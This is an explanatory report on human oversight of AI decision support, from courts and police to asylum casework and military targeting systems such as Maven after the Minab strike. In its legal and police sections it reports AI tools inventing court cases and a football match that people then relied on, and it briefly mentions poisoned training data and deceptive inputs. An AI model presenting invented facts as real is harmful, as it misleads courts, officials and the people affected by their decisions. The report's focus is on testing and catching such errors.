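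The paper also argues that human oversight doesn't justify deploying a poor system. An organisation that expects reviewers to catch errors may spend less on testing, while the reviewers may assume that someone has tested the system. The paper's examples were chosen to illustrate failures, so they can't establish how often oversight fails. But they show that it also fails in ordinary offices, without a war or a deadline of minutes.

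### What a lawyer's signature proves

Courts have been much stricter with lawyers than data protection regulators have been with employers. In June 2025, the High Court in London decided two cases together, usually known as *Ayinde*. In the first, a barrister had challenged a London council over a homeless man's housing and cited five judgments that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included false citations.

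In the second, a man was suing Qatar National Bank, and 18 of the 45 cases cited on his behalf did not exist. His solicitor had relied, without checking, on research the man had done himself with the help of AI. This case is the more interesting one for anyone who approves other people's work, because the solicitor had not used AI himself. He received what looked like finished research from a person, much as a commander receives a folder from his staff.

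The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, and that lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty. It compared this duty to the responsibility of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It considered the threshold for contempt proceedings met in the barrister's case but decided not to start them. The judges said that guidance alone had not prevented the misuse of AI, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

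Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer signed a filing for a colleague who had done the research with ChatGPT. The signer's certification was false because he had not read any of the cases cited, several of which ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm. The signature gave the judge someone to hold responsible, but it was not evidence that the signer had checked the cases.

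Even a real check can fail if nobody connects it to the final document. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a more recent Florida appeal, *JMOR Properties v Artist Alley Townhomes*. The lawyer told the court that he had found the invented cases in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. If his account is true, he did the verification that *Ayinde* requires, but because of a filing mistake the court received the uncorrected draft. Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, wants each approval tied to a specific version so that later changes are visible.

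He gives another example of checking that worked. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, AI-produced court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had never seen them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the named transcriber.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety advisory group led by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa the following month. The group relied on West Midlands Police's assessment of the risk of disorder. The police material referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place, and there was no opposing lawyer to check the force's claims in time.

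The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the force had not used AI and that the mistake came from an ordinary internet search. In January 2026, he corrected this in a letter to the committee. The false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. His first answer may have been honest, because nothing in the police material identified the match as the product of a language model, and he apparently couldn't find out for weeks.

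The error was hidden from an official who read only the document, because police in Birmingham would naturally mention a match in London. A fixture list would have exposed it.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the case for the home secretary and found several inaccuracies besides the one from Copilot. He attributed much of the problem to confirmation bias, as the force had looked for evidence to support the ban, so it would be wrong to blame the ban on Copilot. Confirmation bias is different from trusting a machine too much, but the two can easily combine. An officer who wants an example of trouble and asks a chatbot for one is likely to get it and accept it without checking.

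### Asylum interviews in summary

The British Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested a language model on a task closer to intelligence work. Caseworkers have to establish from an interview transcript, which can be long, what the applicant fears and whether the account is credible. The pilot gave them an AI-written summary. In an April 2025 evaluation, the Home Office reported that the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case.

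It also reported that 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and that it had removed them from the pilot. A missing reference makes a true statement harder to check, while an inaccurate summary may misstate why a person fled. The evaluation combines the two faults in one figure, so the share with factual errors could be well below 9 percent. But the figure covers only the faults that somebody found. Fewer than half of the users said the tool gave them the correct information.

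The Home Office removed the faulty summaries, so the pilot couldn't establish how many of them caseworkers would have caught. Caseworkers could still check the summaries against the transcript. But if a woman mentions a threat from her uncle once, on page 14, and the summary leaves it out, following up every reference in the summary won't lead a caseworker to it. The caseworker would have to read the whole transcript to find the threat, and would lose most of the 23 minutes saved.

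A fair test would leave the faulty summaries in, with a second team ready to stop any wrong decision, and compare the outcomes with those of caseworkers who had only the transcript. Without such a test, the effect on the quality of decisions is mostly a guess, although the time saving has been measured.

### Time, secrecy and appeal

Under both the civilian rules and the law of war, a final signature is no substitute for checking. *Ayinde* makes a lawyer responsible for checking research that he receives from others, and the ICRC's commentary makes a commander responsible for assessing the reliability of intelligence that he receives from others. The SCHUFA ruling and the ICO's recruitment report also provide a way to test whether the person who gives final approval still decides anything, which the law of war mostly leaves to interpretation. An investigator could ask how often commanders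 reject what the software proposes, and whether they examine the ordinary proposals as closely as the unusual ones.

The most obvious difference between checking a legal citation and checking a military target is time. A lawyer can look up a judgment in a few minutes, and a court can postpone a hearing, so a lawyer who cites a non-existent case has almost no excuse. An officer may have to decide whether to strike a rocket launcher before it drives away, and the law of war accordingly requires only what is feasible. The difference is much smaller for a fixed building such as the Minab school.

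Secrecy is harder to overcome. SCHUFA also kept its method secret, but OQ knew that a lender had refused her and could complain to a regulator and then go to court. Lawyers' false citations tend to be discovered because opponents can check the same law reports and have a strong reason to do so. Nobody at a targeting board has the same interest in proving a target folder wrong, and the people who live at the address don't know the folder exists. An army can't publish its target list, but it could assign some of its own staff to argue against the targets on it.

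Civilian law can also accept weaker initial checks because people have a right to appeal. A British employer may leave a rejection to software partly because the candidate can contest it, and an asylum seeker who loses can usually appeal to a tribunal. These remedies are slow and often come too late to undo all the harm, but they involve the person who knows the facts best. The furniture maker could clear up the mistake about his shed in one telephone call, but the army would have to call him before the strike, and it has good military reasons not to.

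## What does validating the data and the AI system involve?

If an army can't call the furniture maker to check its old database entry for his shed, it has to find the mistake itself. It can do much of this work long before anyone proposes a strike, by validating the database and the software that passes the entry on. This validation has to be repeated because buildings change hands and suppliers replace their AI models.

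### Dates, origins and expiry

The date on the shed's entry might be when a satellite photographed the building, when the analyst typed in the entry or when a colleague corrected the spelling. An officer who sees last year's date may assume that somebody looked at the shed last year. The database therefore needs separate fields for when somebody observed the place, when somebody entered the information and when somebody last confirmed it with new evidence.

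The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has rules for describing and citing sources in written reports. Under its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts add a description when the information in a source dates from a very different time than the source itself. A 2026 report that relies on a 2018 photograph would need one. Analysts should also cite the most original source they can use. For the shed, that would be whatever the analyst looked at more than eight years ago, not a later folder containing a copy of his entry. If three reports cite the same original source, an officer can see that they amount to one piece of evidence.

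Similarly, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires staff to record where data came from and what happened to it between being collected and entering the AI system.

Each record also needs an expiry date based on how quickly that kind of place changes. If 2 percent of an enemy's workshops change their use each year, about 15 percent of the records on them will be wrong after eight years. An army that accepts no more than 4 percent of these records being wrong has to recheck them every two years. It could recheck airfields less often because they are hard to convert to another use, but it would have to recheck rented houses much more often.

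An expired record is still useful for finding the building, so it should stay in the database, but the software should keep it off target lists until somebody renews it with new evidence. If an analyst can renew a record with one click, the database will soon contain old information with recent dates. The army also has to decide who may override an expiry date, and should record that person's name and reasons. Otherwise commanders in a hurry could bypass expiry dates, as they reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike.

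This creates a lot of work, but the army can predict how much. If each of 10,000 records expires after two years, staff have to renew about 20 every working day. At an hour per record, three analysts could manage that. An army that can't spare three analysts will see a backlog grow, and it is better to discover the shortage in peacetime than just before a war.

### Links and corrections

A link between two databases, such as the one missing in the Minab case, requires both to use the same identifier for the same building. Matching records by location alone is risky where a school and a naval base share a block, because a note about one could be attached to the other.

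A correction must also reach every copy of the record, including those in target folders, on target lists and in the files that a language model searches. An army can test this by changing a harmless dummy record and timing how long the change takes to appear in each copy. If it takes three weeks to reach the target folders, staff will know that any folder could be three weeks behind the database.

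People who notice a mistake need a way to report it, and someone must be responsible for answering them by a deadline. Until they do, the record should be marked as disputed. An enemy might try to exploit this by having someone report that a barracks is a school, so a report should trigger a check but not change the label automatically. The number of reports still unanswered after a month would be a simple measure of whether the procedure works.

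### Auditing a random sample

An army can have all these procedures and still have bad records, so it also needs audits. Auditors draw records at random and compare each with current evidence from outside the database, such as a new photograph, a business register or a school's website. If staff choose the records, they will probably pick ones that somebody has complained about or that they need for an operation, and those may be much better or worse than the rest.

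An audit can reveal errors that don't show up in reviewers' results. The earlier list of 1,000 proposed targets contained 50 errors, 40 of them hidden, so a random sample of 100 targets would contain about 5 errors. The independent evidence in that example exposes only 70 percent of hidden errors, so the auditors might find 4 of the 5.

Four errors in a sample of 100 records give a rough estimate of the error rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 10 percent. The result would still give the commander good reason to doubt that only 1 percent of the list is wrong. In a large database, 16 errors in a sample of 400 would narrow the interval to about 2 to 6 percent. Auditors could also sample old and new records separately, because a low average error rate may hide a high rate in one quarter.

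### The task and the error that matters

Testers have to begin with the decision the system will support. An officer looking for military sites needs to know how often a site with lorries is military, and a test of how well the vision model finds lorries won't establish that.

That decision can change after the test. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, note that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators later used it for targeting after experimenting with it. They call this "intention creep" and argue that a new use may require a new legal review. It should also require new tests, because a model reliable enough to suggest where an analyst might look next may be far too unreliable to suggest bombing targets.

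The British directive requires a clear definition of an AI system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it has shown acceptable performance. For the vision model, these might be daylight pictures of desert ports from two particular satellites. Developers must also tell anyone who uses a model about its known errors and weaknesses.

Testers also have to decide which error matters most. For software that proposes targets, the most important error is marking a civilian building as military, while for software that identifies schools for a no-strike list, it is missing a school. The second kind of software could reasonably flag ten buildings that turn out not to be schools in order to find one more that is.

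### How most flags can be wrong

In this example, a vision model examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 are military. Its sensitivity is 95 percent, so it flags 95 percent of the military objects. Its specificity is 97 percent, so it leaves 97 percent of the civilian objects unflagged.

| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |
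| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 484 flags, or 39 percent, are correct. The model wrongly flags only a small share of civilian objects, but there are 49 civilian objects for every military one, so the wrong flags outnumber the correct ones.

If p is the share of objects that are military, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of flags that are right is:

sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

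The result depends heavily on p. If half the objects were military, 97 percent of the model's flags would be right. A supplier who tested the model on equal numbers of barracks and civilian buildings could therefore truthfully report that 97 percent of its flags were right, but only 39 percent would be right when the army used it in a real city. The British directive suggests including extra examples of rare objects so that a model learns to recognise them. That is sensible for training, but anyone who measures errors on such data has to recalculate the result for the real proportions.

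Overall accuracy is even less helpful. The model classifies 97 percent of the objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 98 percent.

For 90 percent of its flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the model could wrongly flag only about 21 of the 9,800 civilian objects, or 0.2 percent instead of 3 percent. Even without that improvement, it could save analysts a great deal of work by reducing the number of objects they examine from 10,000 to 484. But anyone who used those 484 objects as a list of targets would attack more civilian objects than military ones.

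The 3 percent is also an average. Suppose 800 of the civilian objects are industrial sheds. The model could wrongly flag 204 of the sheds and 90 of the other 9,000 objects and still have the same specificity. The error rate would then be more than 25 percent for sheds like the furniture maker's and 1 percent for the other civilian objects. Test reports should therefore give the errors for each type of object and each region, even where the results are poor.

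### Choosing the test cases

The British directive divides data into three sets. Developers train the model on one and use another to check whether they have trained it enough. A separate team then verifies the model's performance on the third, which is collected separately where possible. If developers split one collection of photographs at random, pictures of the same shed could end up in both the training and the verification data. The model might then do well because it was trained on pictures of that shed.

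The pictures should come from sensors like those the army will use in operations. They must cover realistic edge cases, and the directive asks for some at and beyond the limits of the system's intended conditions. If the model is meant for daylight, testers should also test it at dusk.

Testers need correct answers to compare with the model's output, and these have to come from evidence that somebody has checked recently, even though the army's own database would be a more convenient source. If the database labels a school as a naval building, a test based on it will reward a model for repeating the label and penalize it for contradicting the label. The need for checked evidence makes good test cases harder to produce, and is another reason to audit the data before testing the software.

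Assaad and Dorsey think it is almost impossible to build a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield. They are probably right, but testers can still record which conditions their test cases leave out, so that an officer knows when she is using the system in one of those conditions.

### Missing, stale and deceptive inputs

A system may perform well when its data is complete and accurate, and badly when it isn't. Testers can withhold one source at a time, such as all radar images, and see how the output changes. A good system would flag fewer targets or report lower confidence, while a system that still produced the same number of targets with the same scores would be dangerous.

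To test how the system handles stale data, testers can pair an eight-year-old database entry with yesterday's photograph, as in the shed example. The system passes if its output shows the entry's age or if it sends the case to an analyst. It fails if it outputs "active repair workshop". Testers should try many combinations of dates, because a system that handles a missing date well may still mishandle an old one.

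To test how the system handles deception, they can use inflatable tanks, military vehicles under civilian covers and false reports like those an enemy might plant. The British directive requires security analyses to consider both misleading inputs and poisoned training data, which an adversary has altered to cause errors later. Developers must also show that the system behaves safely on inputs outside its intended conditions. For example, a vision model trained without images of snow might safely return no result for a snow-covered bus, but it shouldn't classify the bus as a missile launcher.

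### After an update

Retraining can damage a model's existing abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers might train the vision model on a new kind of rocket launcher and find that it now mistakes fire engines for launchers. The British directive therefore requires tests of both new and existing behaviour after an update. Repeating the old tests is called regression testing.

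A model can also get worse without any update, because the conditions it works in change. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. The enemy may have repainted its lorries, or the army may have moved to a region with different buildings. The British directive requires monitoring of both the system's performance and the conditions in which it works. To monitor performance, somebody has to take a sample of recent outputs and find out which were right, because a dashboard that only counts detections doesn't show this.

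*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal aimed at the US Department of Defense, offers a way to organise validation. Developers state explicit claims about the system, attach evidence to each, and maintain both while the system is in use. For example, they might claim that the model wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of industrial sheds around a certain gulf, and cite a test report from March as evidence. If the supplier replaces the model in June, staff can see at once that the report no longer supports the claim.

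Software companies often release a product early and fix faults later. Assaad and Dorsey find this more acceptable where nobody's safety is at stake. Human Rights Watch adds that withdrawing a system after a premature release is not a sufficient safeguard in war. An update can correct later target lists, but by then the military may already have carried out strikes based on the faulty ones.

### Three hundred cases without an error

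An error-free test does not show that a system's error rate is zero. Suppose testers run a system on 300 independent cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, and it would be smaller at higher error rates. The test therefore supports a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent on the error rate. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases, a shortcut known as the rule of three, gives nearly the same bound.

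An error rate of 1 percent would mean about 10 errors in 1,000 decisions on average. The true rate may be much lower or even zero, but testing 300 cases isn't enough to establish that. A single error in the 300 would raise the upper bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. To reduce the bound to 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

The calculation requires the 300 cases to be independent. If they are ten photographs each of 30 buildings, and the model gives the same result for all ten photographs of a building, the testers effectively have 30 cases, and the upper bound is about 10 percent. The bound is also about 10 percent for each region if they want separate results for ten regions and have only 30 cases from each. The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, which is a big assumption at the start of a war in another country.

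### Can a commander rely on the summary?

Many summaries of the same reports can be acceptable, so testers of a language model have to decide in advance what a good one must contain. Before anyone sees the model's output, experienced analysts could list the facts that a commander would need from each of 200 bundles of old intelligence reports. A summary is faithful if the reports support every statement in it, complete if it includes every fact on the analysts' list, and traceable if each statement's link leads to the passage that supports it.

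The results for these qualities belong in separate columns, rather than in a single figure like the one from Britain's asylum pilot, because a summary can be faithful and still omit a fact such as the sale of the shed.

To test completeness, testers can insert a decisive sentence into a bundle, such as "the army sold this building in 2018". They can put it on page 2 in some copies and page 140 in others and count how often it appears in the summary. They should repeat each test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Varying the request would also be useful, because an officer who asks for military sites around the port needs to learn about the sale as much as one who asks who owns the buildings.

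Testers should pay special attention to words that express uncertainty. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) assigns percentages to such words. "Likely" or "probable" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. A summary that drops "probably" from a statement about the shed hides a chance of up to 45 percent that the statement is wrong.

The standards also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. An analyst might think it likely that the shed is a workshop but have low confidence in that judgement because her only source is old. Her report must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. A language model that shortens two sentences to one could easily undo that precaution, so testers should check whether the shortened text keeps both statements.

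Validators have to open the links to check traceability. A link fails if it leads to another AI summary, even a correct one. It also fails if it leads to a 90-page file with no indication of where to look, because a busy officer won't find the passage.

### Planted errors

Software can pass all these tests and still work badly with the people who use it. The British directive requires developers to involve users in testing, including after they retrain the system. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an army can't show that its oversight works by counting how many people approved a target.

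A small team can test what reviewers catch by adding folders with known mistakes to their ordinary queue. The team must make sure that nobody can act on these folders. The mistakes might include an old record, the wrong building or an unsupported word such as "active". Reviewers know that the team does this but not which folders it has changed. The team also has to establish the truth about some unaltered folders to measure how often reviewers reject correct ones.

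The planted errors must be rare enough that reviewers don't become suspicious, which makes the test slow. If reviewers handle 1,000 folders a week and one in 200 contains a planted error, the team will have 60 results after twelve weeks. If reviewers catch 45 of them, the detection rate is 75 percent, with a confidence interval from about 63 to 84 percent.

Many organisations would find it easier to count how often reviewers overrule the system. But as the Spanish police figures illustrated, frequent agreement can have very different causes. Let e be the share of the system's proposals that are wrong, d the share of wrong proposals that reviewers overrule and f the share of correct proposals that they overrule by mistake. The override rate is then:

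o = ed + (1 − e)f

A manager can't tell from the override rate alone whether reviewers are catching the system's errors. If reviewers override 2 percent of proposals, the system could be wrong 2 percent of the time and the reviewers could be catching every error. The system could also be wrong 20 percent of the time, with reviewers catching only one error in ten. In that case, they approve 18 wrong proposals out of every 100 they review.

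Planted errors make it possible to estimate the missing figures. If reviewers overrule half of the planted errors and 1 percent of the correct folders, and the overall override rate is 2 percent, then e, the share of proposals that are wrong, is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.50 − 0.01), or about 2 percent. Since reviewers miss half of these errors, about 1 proposal in 100 is wrong and gets through.

This calculation works only if the planted errors are as easy to find as the real ones. If every planted error is visible in the folder, the estimate will leave out hidden errors. The team should include some folders that look perfect but describe a building whose use has changed. If reviewers catch almost none of these, the army needs to give them another source.

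Review times help to interpret the results. If a folder takes ten minutes to read and the median review lasts 40 seconds, reviewers aren't reading most folders. A long review proves less, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. It is more informative to record whether reviewers opened the photograph, asked for a new one, or spent longer on folders with planted errors. Managers should be careful about turning any of these figures into a target, because a rule such as a ten-minute minimum may only teach people to wait before they click.

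Someone other than the reviewers also has to act on the results. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, in which people follow a system's performance over many tasks and can retrain it or change how staff work. If reviewers miss most errors in records from one region, a systemic overseer could withdraw the system there, which an individual reviewer usually can't do.

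The British directive suggests comparing AI with existing practice. Where AI replaces human decisions, its developers may be able to argue that it creates no greater risk than the people did. To support that argument, testers would have to give the same folders to staff working without the AI. The comparison might favour the AI, since people also overlook old records, but it should cover the kinds of error that kill civilians as well as the average error rate.

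### Official rules and actual practice

Official rules already require much of this work. ODNI's analytic standards require analysts to describe the age of their information and possible enemy deception, and to consider other explanations. Every US intelligence agency must regularly evaluate its products against these standards. The director approved them again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the agencies' public website.

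These rules don't necessarily apply to a target database. The sourcing directive covers only the types of product that agencies designate, which can include databases. A short essay about a naval base might therefore need careful citations even if the database entry for the same base does not. In urgent cases, an agency may also issue a product without full sourcing and add the rest up to 30 days later. At the average pace of its strikes in the Iran war, the United States would hit about 10,000 targets in that time.

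Even in written reports, agencies have used "levels of confidence" inconsistently. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, attributed this to the 2007 standards, which required the levels but didn't define them. The 2015 text doesn't define them either. Two agencies may therefore mean different things by "high confidence," and software that puts their reports on one map won't resolve the difference.

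Newer rules deal with AI directly. Federal News Network reports that ODNI has issued a standard for citing public and commercial data, including services that use AI. A U.S. law calls for policies on auditing the models that intelligence agencies use and for guidelines on tracking which other systems are affected when a model is retrained or retired. That tracking would matter in a system such as Maven, where one model's output can become another's input.

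The British directive is more detailed, but it distinguishes between what staff "must" do and what they "should" do. They must keep separate verification data and monitor performance. The directive recommends, but does not require, that an expert make additional checks on AI output that supports important or risky decisions. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells units that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. This is honest about a new field, but readers can't infer from the directive how well Britain tests a particular system.

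According to CSIS, contracts do not yet set out the duty to monitor performance in concrete terms. Without such terms, an army may have a duty to monitor a model but no right to the data it needs to do so. The Defence AI Centre, part of the ministry, has since published a handbook for the people who build and use these systems. The law firm Burges Salmon says the handbook indicates how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence for their systems.

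*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the rules that US defence officials follow when they buy software. Lugo and Davis imagined a programme called Targeting AI, which combines images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. They traced it through the required planning documents and rated how well the rules covered five concerns.

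| Concern | Coverage | What the rules leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | The origin of training data, the quality of labels and the version of each dataset |
| Testing | Explicit, with supplementary guidance | The core testing rules contain little that is specific to AI |
| Security and traceability | Partial | Which data, model and software went into each release |
| Updates and monitoring | Partial | When falling performance requires retraining or new approval |
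| Human oversight | Partial | How to check that oversight works before development starts |

They did the same for an invented flight-planning program without AI and found the rules generally sufficient. This suggests that the gaps are specific to AI and not a result of the rules being vague in general.

The ratings are the judgement of one person, the author with experience of defence acquisition, so another expert might disagree about where "partial" ends. The study also examined documents for an imaginary programme, so it can't show how real programmes perform. An office may do much more than the rules demand, or may ignore them.

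If a real version of Targeting AI recommended a school as a target, these gaps could leave investigators unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned training data, a compromised model or a fault in the code, because nobody had to record which versions of each went into the release. Offices may also fail to ask for protections that the core rules don't mention. Lugo and Davis expect such offices to depend more on local expertise or the contractor's own approaches, which could leave the company that sells the model to decide when it has become too inaccurate to use.

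## How should each decision be verified, and can another AI do it?

Even an army that audits its records and tests its model well will have some wrong entries left, so its staff have to find out whether the entry for the building they plan to hit is one of them.

In this invented example, an enemy army used to store rations and tents in a long brick depot on a main road outside a town. Families from the town now take their children there for vaccinations, but the people planning an offensive don't know that. Three weeks before the offensive, a language model's summary describes the place as an "active supply depot", with a confidence score of 0.93 and a note that three sources agree.

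### Eight steps for one building

A targeteer first writes down the claim that must be true: "Enemy forces are storing military supplies in this building this week, and nobody is treating patients there." The claim mentions patients because Article 57 also requires attackers to check for special protection, which clinics have. A lawyer confirms that the claim, if true, would make the building a lawful target. A vaguer claim, such as "the depot is a valid target", would be hard to test against a photograph.

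An intelligence analyst then opens the underlying evidence, because the summary may have left out a date or a caveat. She finds a database entry, a report from an allied army and a satellite picture. The allied report calls the building a "reported storage site", which is weaker than "active supply depot". The picture shows two white vans at the loading bay.

Next she checks when someone last observed military use. A colleague edited the entry eighteen months ago, but only to correct the coordinates, and the observation behind it is seven years old. Just Security notes that officers reportedly skipped this check at Minab.

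The fourth step is to trace where each source got its information. The analyst calls the allied liaison officer and learns that his army copied the entry from a shared list, which came from the same database. Two of the three sources therefore rest on one old observation. The picture is independent of that observation, but clinics get deliveries too, so the vans could be there whether or not the claim is true.

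Somebody other than the targeteer should now look for evidence against the claim, because the targeteer has spent days preparing the strike and will probably search for depots. An officer from the civilian-harm team, who reads the local language, searches for clinics, schools and shelters on that road. She finds a health ministry notice about vaccinations "at the old army store", with no street address. Such searches can be quick. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the Minab school even in a scan of Iranian business listings. But finding nothing would prove little, since a village clinic may have no website.

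This step needs dedicated staff. Human Rights Watch credits US forces with improving their procedures in recent years, partly through teams that advised on the civilian environment. ProPublica describes a civilian-harm programme that called for mapping civilians' locations before an attack, but the programme ended in 2025.

The notice might refer to another old store, so the staff need an independent source. A collection manager, the officer who assigns satellites and other sensors, orders pictures on four mornings. An imagery specialist describes them before anyone tells her about the label or the notice. She reports no guards, and people arriving on foot on three of the mornings, many with small children. The staff could also ask an aid organisation for its list of clinics. They would ask for the whole province, because a question about one building might reveal the plan.

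Public information can also mislead. 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts* describes an anonymous account on X that mistook a quarry in Yemen for an underground Houthi base. Days later, an alleged US strike on the quarry killed eight people. The account apologised, and a defence official said that the military does not choose targets from such posts. Whether or not the posts played any part, staff should recheck a target if even an unconfirmed post says it is a clinic, but should require more than such a post before attacking a site as a base.

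The analyst then records the remaining doubt in a sentence that must reach the commander unchanged: "Patients were seen on three of four mornings, but nobody has seen the rear half, which could still hold military stores." This is more useful than "moderate confidence" because the commander can tell what further evidence would help.

The commander refuses the strike. If the army still kept supplies in the rear half, the staff would have to start again with a new claim, and the lawyer would face much harder questions about a clinic that shares a building with a military store. The commander should also delay if the check is incomplete. If clouds had hidden the depot on all four mornings, the staff would still know almost nothing about its present use.

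Anyone who finds a serious problem should be able to put a hold on the target that only a named senior officer can lift, in writing. Commanders can bypass a warning more easily if there is no hold, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike. Somebody must also correct the database and add the clinic to the no-strike list, or the next staff will start with the same record that lists it as a depot.

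If all this takes four hours of work per target, 50 analysts need ten eight-hour days for 1,000 targets. An army with weeks to plan can find that time or shorten the list.

### A target that moves

Suppose a drone crew finds what looks like a rocket launcher on a lorry that may drive away within ten minutes. The crew still has to check whether it is one, but staff must do some of that work in advance.

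| Step | Depot, planned for weeks | Launcher, ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Targeteer and lawyer write it for this building | Crew applies a description that a lawyer approved earlier |
| Open the evidence | Analyst opens the entry, report and picture | Crew looks at the video itself as well as the software's label |
| Check the date | Analyst counts years since the last observation | Crew counts seconds since it last saw the vehicle |
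| Trace origins | Analyst telephones the ally | Analyst checks whether two alerts came from one camera |
| Seek evidence against | Civilian-harm officer searches public records | Second crew member looks for civilians and signs of a crane or fire engine |
| Get an independent source | Collection manager orders pictures, specialist describes them | Crew asks for radar or another drone, if one is near |
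| Record doubt | Analyst writes it in the brief | Crew states it on a recorded channel |
| Refuse or delay | Commander takes the depot off the list | Commander or crew breaks off, and the launcher may escape |

Old records matter less here, but the crew can easily confuse one vehicle with another. If the launcher drives under a bridge and a lorry comes out the other side, the crew has to establish that it is the same vehicle. Wolf observes that existing procedures usually require staff either to classify an object (is this a launcher?) or to identify it (is this the launcher we approved?). When software selects a target whose location is unknown, staff have to do both.

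The law allows a quicker check when waiting would lose an important target. This doesn't apply to everything near the launcher, because schools and clinics along its likely routes don't move, and staff can map them weeks before the crew takes off.

### What does a score of 0.93 mean?

The 0.93 beside the depot can only be the probability of whatever the model estimated, though it looks like a 93 percent probability that the building is a lawful target. The model might have estimated whether the roof belongs to a warehouse, or whether the documents in the file support the words "supply depot". If the file contains little besides the old entry, the documents could get a high score even if the building is full of patients.

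Even if the model estimated the right thing, a score of 0.93 means a 93 percent chance of being correct only if the score is calibrated, so that about 93 in 100 cases with scores near 0.93 turn out to be correct. Testers can check this by collecting several hundred such cases and establishing the truth about each. Until they do, an officer can at best use the score to rank cases. A language model can also produce "0.93" as text that isn't based on any count of past successes.

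A calibrated score may become wrong when the army uses the model somewhere else. Suppose testers calibrated the score on a set of buildings, half of them military. A score of 0.93 means odds of about 13.3 to 1. Since the odds began at 1 to 1, the model's evidence multiplied them by 13.3. Around the depot, only 1 similar building in 20 is military, so the odds begin at 1 to 19. The same evidence raises them to 13.3 to 19, a probability of about 41 percent.

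Weather and camouflage also affect accuracy. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Military Times, Maven's rate of correct identification was roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. The models have changed since, so these figures don't describe Maven today, but an officer who relied on the 60 percent average in bad conditions would have greatly overestimated its accuracy. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, told the same outlet that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are still camouflaged.

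Even if the 0.93 were calibrated for this kind of building, about 70 of every 1,000 targets with that score would be wrong. To find out whether the depot is one of them, the staff need evidence the model didn't have. Suppose a queue of families appears in half of morning pictures of clinics, but in only 1 in 50 pictures of depots. One picture of such a queue would divide the odds that the building is a depot by 25, lowering the probability from 93 to about 35 percent. The approver should therefore ask what the model estimated, which data it used and how old that data was.

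### What changed in Maven after Minab?

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a news item of 22 September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source data on civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

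These details appear to come from Bloomberg. A Russian news item, 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, attributes the same changes to Bloomberg via the agency RIA Novosti, so the two items do not independently confirm each other. According to Hindustan Times, a source told Bloomberg that Palantir's new tools look for "factors that would disqualify a target" and for inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed.

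On-the-record official statements are much less specific. Admiral Cooper told Congress that Central Command was working to reduce civilian harm, and the command held a symposium on the subject in October, according to The Straits Times. Neither shows how well the new software works.

The extra open-source data could be the most valuable change, depending on what it contains. Defense One suggested in March that the public data in Maven might include social media posts containing hints about where enemy forces were moving. Such posts help an army find targets, but to notice that a depot has become a clinic, the army needs health notices, business listings and maps in the local language.

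Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. It also can't correct outdated information in the authoritative databases, so flagging the depot might save the building this month but leave the false entry in place for the next command. The limit is reasonable because an automatic correction could replace a true label with a false one in every later target folder. But it means a person still has to correct the record after each confirmed flag.

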